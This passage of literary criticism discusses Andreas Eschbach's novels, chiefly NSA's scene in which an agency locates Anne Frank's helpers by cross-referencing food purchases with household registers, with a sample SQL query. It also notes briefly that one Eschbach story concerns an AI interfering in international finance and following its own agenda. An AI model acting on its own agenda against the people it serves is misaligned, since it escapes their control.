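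Later in the book, Fontanelli secretly pays for computer models that simulate how the world might develop, because a prophecy obliges him to use the money to give humanity back its lost future. The models show civilisation destroying itself. His adviser, Malcolm McCaine, decides that only a small elite can survive and breaks with him. The page numbers of the paperback also count upwards in billions of dollars, with notes on what such sums correspond to. The note for one billion gives the yearly damage that a beetle, the western corn rootworm, does to American farming.

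A writer does not need to be a programmer to use this arithmetic in a story. The American writer Mack Reynolds had already used it in "Compounded Interest" (1956), a short story in which a time traveller makes the deposit himself and returns every century with investment advice.

### The calorie query in "NSA"

Eschbach's former occupation is much more obvious in *NSA – Nationales Sicherheits-Amt* (2018), an alternate history in which the English mathematician Charles Babbage gets his steam-driven computer working in 1851. Germans have portable telephones and online forums by the 1920s, and in 1933 the Nazis take over an agency in Weimar that has monitored the data network since the days of the Kaiser. They leave the agency largely alone, partly because those who know of it assume that the "NS" in its name stands for "National Socialist".

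In the first chapter of Eschbach's novel *nsa* (Czech edition, 2021), the SS leader Heinrich Himmler visits the agency on 5 October 1942 to decide whether it is worth keeping. If he closes it, several of its men will probably go to the eastern front. The staff have prepared a demonstration, in which August Adamek, the head of the agency, does the talking while a young programmer, Helene Bodenkamp, types the commands.

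Adamek starts from the abolition of cash in July 1933. Since then everyone has paid by card or telephone, so the agency knows what each person has bought in the past nine years, when and where. He has Helene call up his own purchases and keep only the food. Another table gives the nutritional value of each food. Potatoes have 77 kilocalories (kcal) per 100 grams, so the two kilos he bought recently contained 1,540 kcal. Over a month, his shopping averages about 2,500 kcal a day, a normal amount for a man who lives alone. The last step is to connect these totals with the register of households and divide by the number of people who officially live at each address.

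A made-up household shows what this can reveal. The register lists three residents who each need 2,300 kcal a day, or 6,900 together. Their food purchases come to 11,500 kcal a day. The surplus of 4,600 kcal would feed two more people. In SQL, the standard language for database queries, a programmer can ask for every such household at once:

```sql
SELECT   r.household,
         (p.kcal_per_day - r.residents * 2300) / 2300 AS extra_people
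FROM     register AS r
JOIN     food_purchases AS p ON p.household = r.household
WHERE    p.kcal_per_day > r.residents * 2300 * 1.5
ORDER BY extra_people DESC;
```

The `JOIN` line matches each household in the register with its food purchases. The `WHERE` line keeps only households that buy more than one and a half times what their registered members need, and the second line works out how many more people the surplus would feed. The margin is necessary because, as Adamek concedes, people who do heavy work eat more. It also allows some households to hide someone. Six registered residents could feed three more people without appearing on the list, but a person living alone could not feed even one.

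Adamek's staff expect Himmler to name a German city. He says Amsterdam, and their smiles disappear. But the tables for Amsterdam exist, and when Helene runs the query, two couples without children have the highest figures, with 6,710 and 5,870 kcal a day per person. Together the four people buy over 25,000 kcal a day, enough for ten. The wives are Miep Gies and Elisabeth van Wijk-Voskuijl. Eschbach took both women from history, where they helped to hide Anne Frank and her family.

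The query finds only the helpers, and the SS search one address after another without success because the people in hiding live elsewhere. Other data reveal where the Franks are hiding. Employment records show that the two women work for the same firm, and company records show that it used to belong to Otto Frank, a German Jew who supposedly fled to Switzerland. When the search of the firm's building also fails, Eugen Lettke, an analyst desperate to avoid the front, asks for the floor plan from the land register. It shows rooms behind the wall where the SS men have seen only a bookcase. They arrest eight people, and Himmler has Anne Frank's diary burned. The real arrests came almost two years later, in August 1944, and the diary survived.

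One weak point in the scenario is how much food the helpers can buy in an occupied country at war. Eschbach has Himmler wonder about this aloud and consider rationing everything, which would have made the method useless.

Adamek tells Himmler that the agency's real power comes from combining data that seem harmless on their own. Shops need to record sales, and a city needs to know who lives where. No table shows that two unregistered people live at an address. That emerges only when someone joins the tables, so a customer who buys potatoes can't judge what the record of that purchase may later reveal. Even a single list can be used in ways people didn't foresee. Himmler chose Amsterdam because the city had recorded its residents' religion for tax purposes, and the occupiers could use the list unchanged.

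The agency then refines its search. *Buchbesprechung*, Andrea Herrmann's 2022 review in the software engineering journal *Softwaretechnik-Trends*, describes how the analysts compare the households they have already caught and find that all of them bought an extending ladder and a camping toilet within a short time. Unlike the calorie count, this technique does not require anyone to think of ladders and toilets beforehand, because the pattern comes from the earlier arrests. The agency also considers using household electricity meters, which it can read remotely.

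### What Helene knew

Helene wrote the programs for the demonstration without knowing what they were for. She had only the specifications from Adamek, Lettke and another colleague, and because the data concerned food, she supposed that the government wanted to find out where people had enough to eat. She had tested all the programs and was sure they worked, but on the day of the demonstration her supervisor still warned her of serious consequences if they found nothing.

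She understands only when Adamek explains the method to Himmler, before she starts the search of Amsterdam. She feels sick, but she enters the commands anyway. Eschbach describes her hands as if they were acting without her and calls them traitors. Once the query is running, she thinks of her childhood friend Ruth, who at their school had to sit at the back of the class and was forbidden to give the Hitler salute. She is secretly relieved when the first searches fail. By the end of the chapter she has realised that the same method will lead to the man she loves.

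Eschbach thus separates responsibility for writing a program from responsibility for running it. While Helene was writing the programs, she could honestly say that she didn't know their purpose, although her ignorance suited her employers and she had learned not to ask. When she runs them, she knows their purpose, and her only remaining excuse is fear, which is a serious one in a room full of SS men. Her skill makes matters worse, because a less capable programmer would have unintentionally saved lives.

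Her low standing helps to explain why nobody tells her anything. In the novel, men build computers and women "knit" the programs. According to Herrmann, the standard textbook is pink and compares a program to a recipe or a knitting pattern, which makes it hard to follow for men who neither cook nor knit. Lettke learns to program in secret because he is ashamed of doing women's work, and he comes to think the division is nonsense. Eschbach also gives the technology German names. SQL becomes SAS, for "Strukturierte Abfragesprache", a joke for readers who know what SQL stands for.

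Later Helene uses her access to the agency's systems to protect the man she loves, not out of any principle about data. The technology is eventually used against her too. The agency has logged everything she did at her computer. When she tries to flee, cameras at the station recognise her face, and the system detects that she is boarding a train that doesn't match her ticket. Herrmann reads the novel as a warning about data protection. She points out that electronic payment, smart meters and face recognition already exist or are coming, and doubts that a completely digital life is desirable.

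### From a space station to an AI contest

Four other works deal with technology that Eschbach could have encountered in his studies or his job. *Solarstation* (1996) takes place on a Japanese space station that collects solar energy and beams it to Earth, so hijackers who come aboard could use the station as a weapon. This technology is closer to the aerospace engineering he studied at Stuttgart than to software.

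*Ein König für Deutschland* (2009, "A King for Germany") is about voting machines. A young programmer has written software that can rig an election, and a schoolteacher named Simon König becomes the figurehead of a monarchist party meant to prove that the software works. Such software can behave correctly in every test and still change the count on election day, and without paper ballots there is nothing to recount. A programmer would see the danger quickly, but in 2009 anyone who followed the news could see it too, because in March Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had ruled against the voting computers used in the 2005 election on the grounds that ordinary citizens couldn't check the count.

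In *Herr aller Dinge* (2011), a Japanese boy, Hiroshi Kato, decides that there would be no more rich and poor if machines did all the work. To make enough of them, he needs machines that build more machines. Their number would grow by repeated doubling, like the fortune in *Eine Billion Dollar*, but much faster. If one machine could copy itself every day, and so could every copy, there would be more than a billion machines after thirty days. Fontanelli's inheritance doubles fewer than 27 times in 470 years. Eschbach said a year before *Herr aller Dinge* came out that calculations had inspired "a lot" of his novels. If they did inspire these two, repeated doubling is a good guess for the calculation behind both.

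"Alles Geld der Welt" ("All the Money in the World") opens the anthology *Wie künstlich ist Intelligenz?* (2020) by Eschbach, Klaus N. Frick and colleagues. Alan Cleveland and Rob Mitchell, two computer science students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, have entered an AI contest. They are building an "automatic administrator" that installs updates on a computer network, checks backups, tests disks for errors and looks for security gaps. Their strongest rivals, a billionaire's daughter named Tammy Lyman and her friend Martha Soames, are training an AI that watches a poker table through a camera and gives the player instructions through her earphones. When Alan hears about it, he is furious that he didn't think of it. In his foreword, Frick, the *Perry Rhodan* editor, says the story is about an AI that interferes in international finance and follows its own agenda.

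Eschbach first spends several pages on Alan's money troubles. Alan is in love with Tammy and needs the prize for his career, while she can do whatever she likes. He grills burgers in a fast-food restaurant and reflects that a robot could do the job, but he is still cheaper. He also realises that computer science students like him are working to make robots cheap enough to take such jobs from students. The administrator program is a nicely unglamorous invention that a man who had run a computer consultancy would easily think of.

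Eschbach's statements on surveillance and AI are much harder to find than his stories about them, and there seem to be none on AI from 2025 or 2026. He did give an interview of almost an hour for a German podcast series on whether machines could be conscious. The title of his episode, apparently his own words, is that most science fiction novels are meant as warnings, not instruction manuals, and *NSA* could fairly be described as such a warning.

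### How much the software years explain

Interviewers tend to assume a connection between Eschbach's training and his books. In 2015 karrierefuehrer asked him whether he drew on his studies when describing complex technology, and how writing a novel differed from building a machine. Herrmann, writing about a programmer for readers in software engineering, didn't mention his career.

The best evidence in the texts is detail that the plot doesn't need. When Adamek filters his shopping for food, Himmler asks how the computer can tell, since the article numbers look nothing alike. Adamek replies that the numbers are assigned in sequence and carry no meaning. The category is in a second table and the nutritional value in a third. Database designers work this way so that they store and correct each fact only once. A novelist who had only read about surveillance would probably have had the computer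 pick out the food without explaining how.

The demonstration is just as convincing. The staff put on their best clothes, a colleague rechecks the projector connection, and then the important visitor asks for the one example they haven't prepared. Anyone who has shown software to a client will recognise the moment, and Eschbach ran a consultancy for three years.

But the same chapter shows how much he could achieve by research alone. He never worked in wartime Amsterdam, yet he gives the Franks' former address, the name of the firm and the position of the bookcase as confidently as he describes the database tables. He also didn't need a banking career to write *Eine Billion Dollar*, which discusses criticisms of interest and a tax on currency trading. Technical precision alone is therefore weak evidence of where he learned something. The argument that his software years shaped his fiction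 depends on a few scenes about the work itself, most of them in *NSA*.

A technical mind does not fully explain the weaknesses that critics have found in Eschbach's fiction. The complaint in Publishers Weekly about missing characters concerned *The Carpet Makers*, which has hardly any technology in the foreground. One online reader of *NSA* had the opposite complaint, that the second half follows Helene and Lettke so closely that the surveillance system drops out of view.

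*Die Haarteppichknüpfer* is the hardest of Eschbach's books to explain by his job. Although he wrote it while he was working in computing, it grew out of an image, and programming is not central to it. The carpet makers' custom is like a program in that each generation carries out the same instructions, but that is true of almost any tradition. He wrote his novels about programmers long after he had stopped being one. *Ein König für Deutschland* came out thirteen years after he left the consultancy, and *NSA* twenty-two years after.
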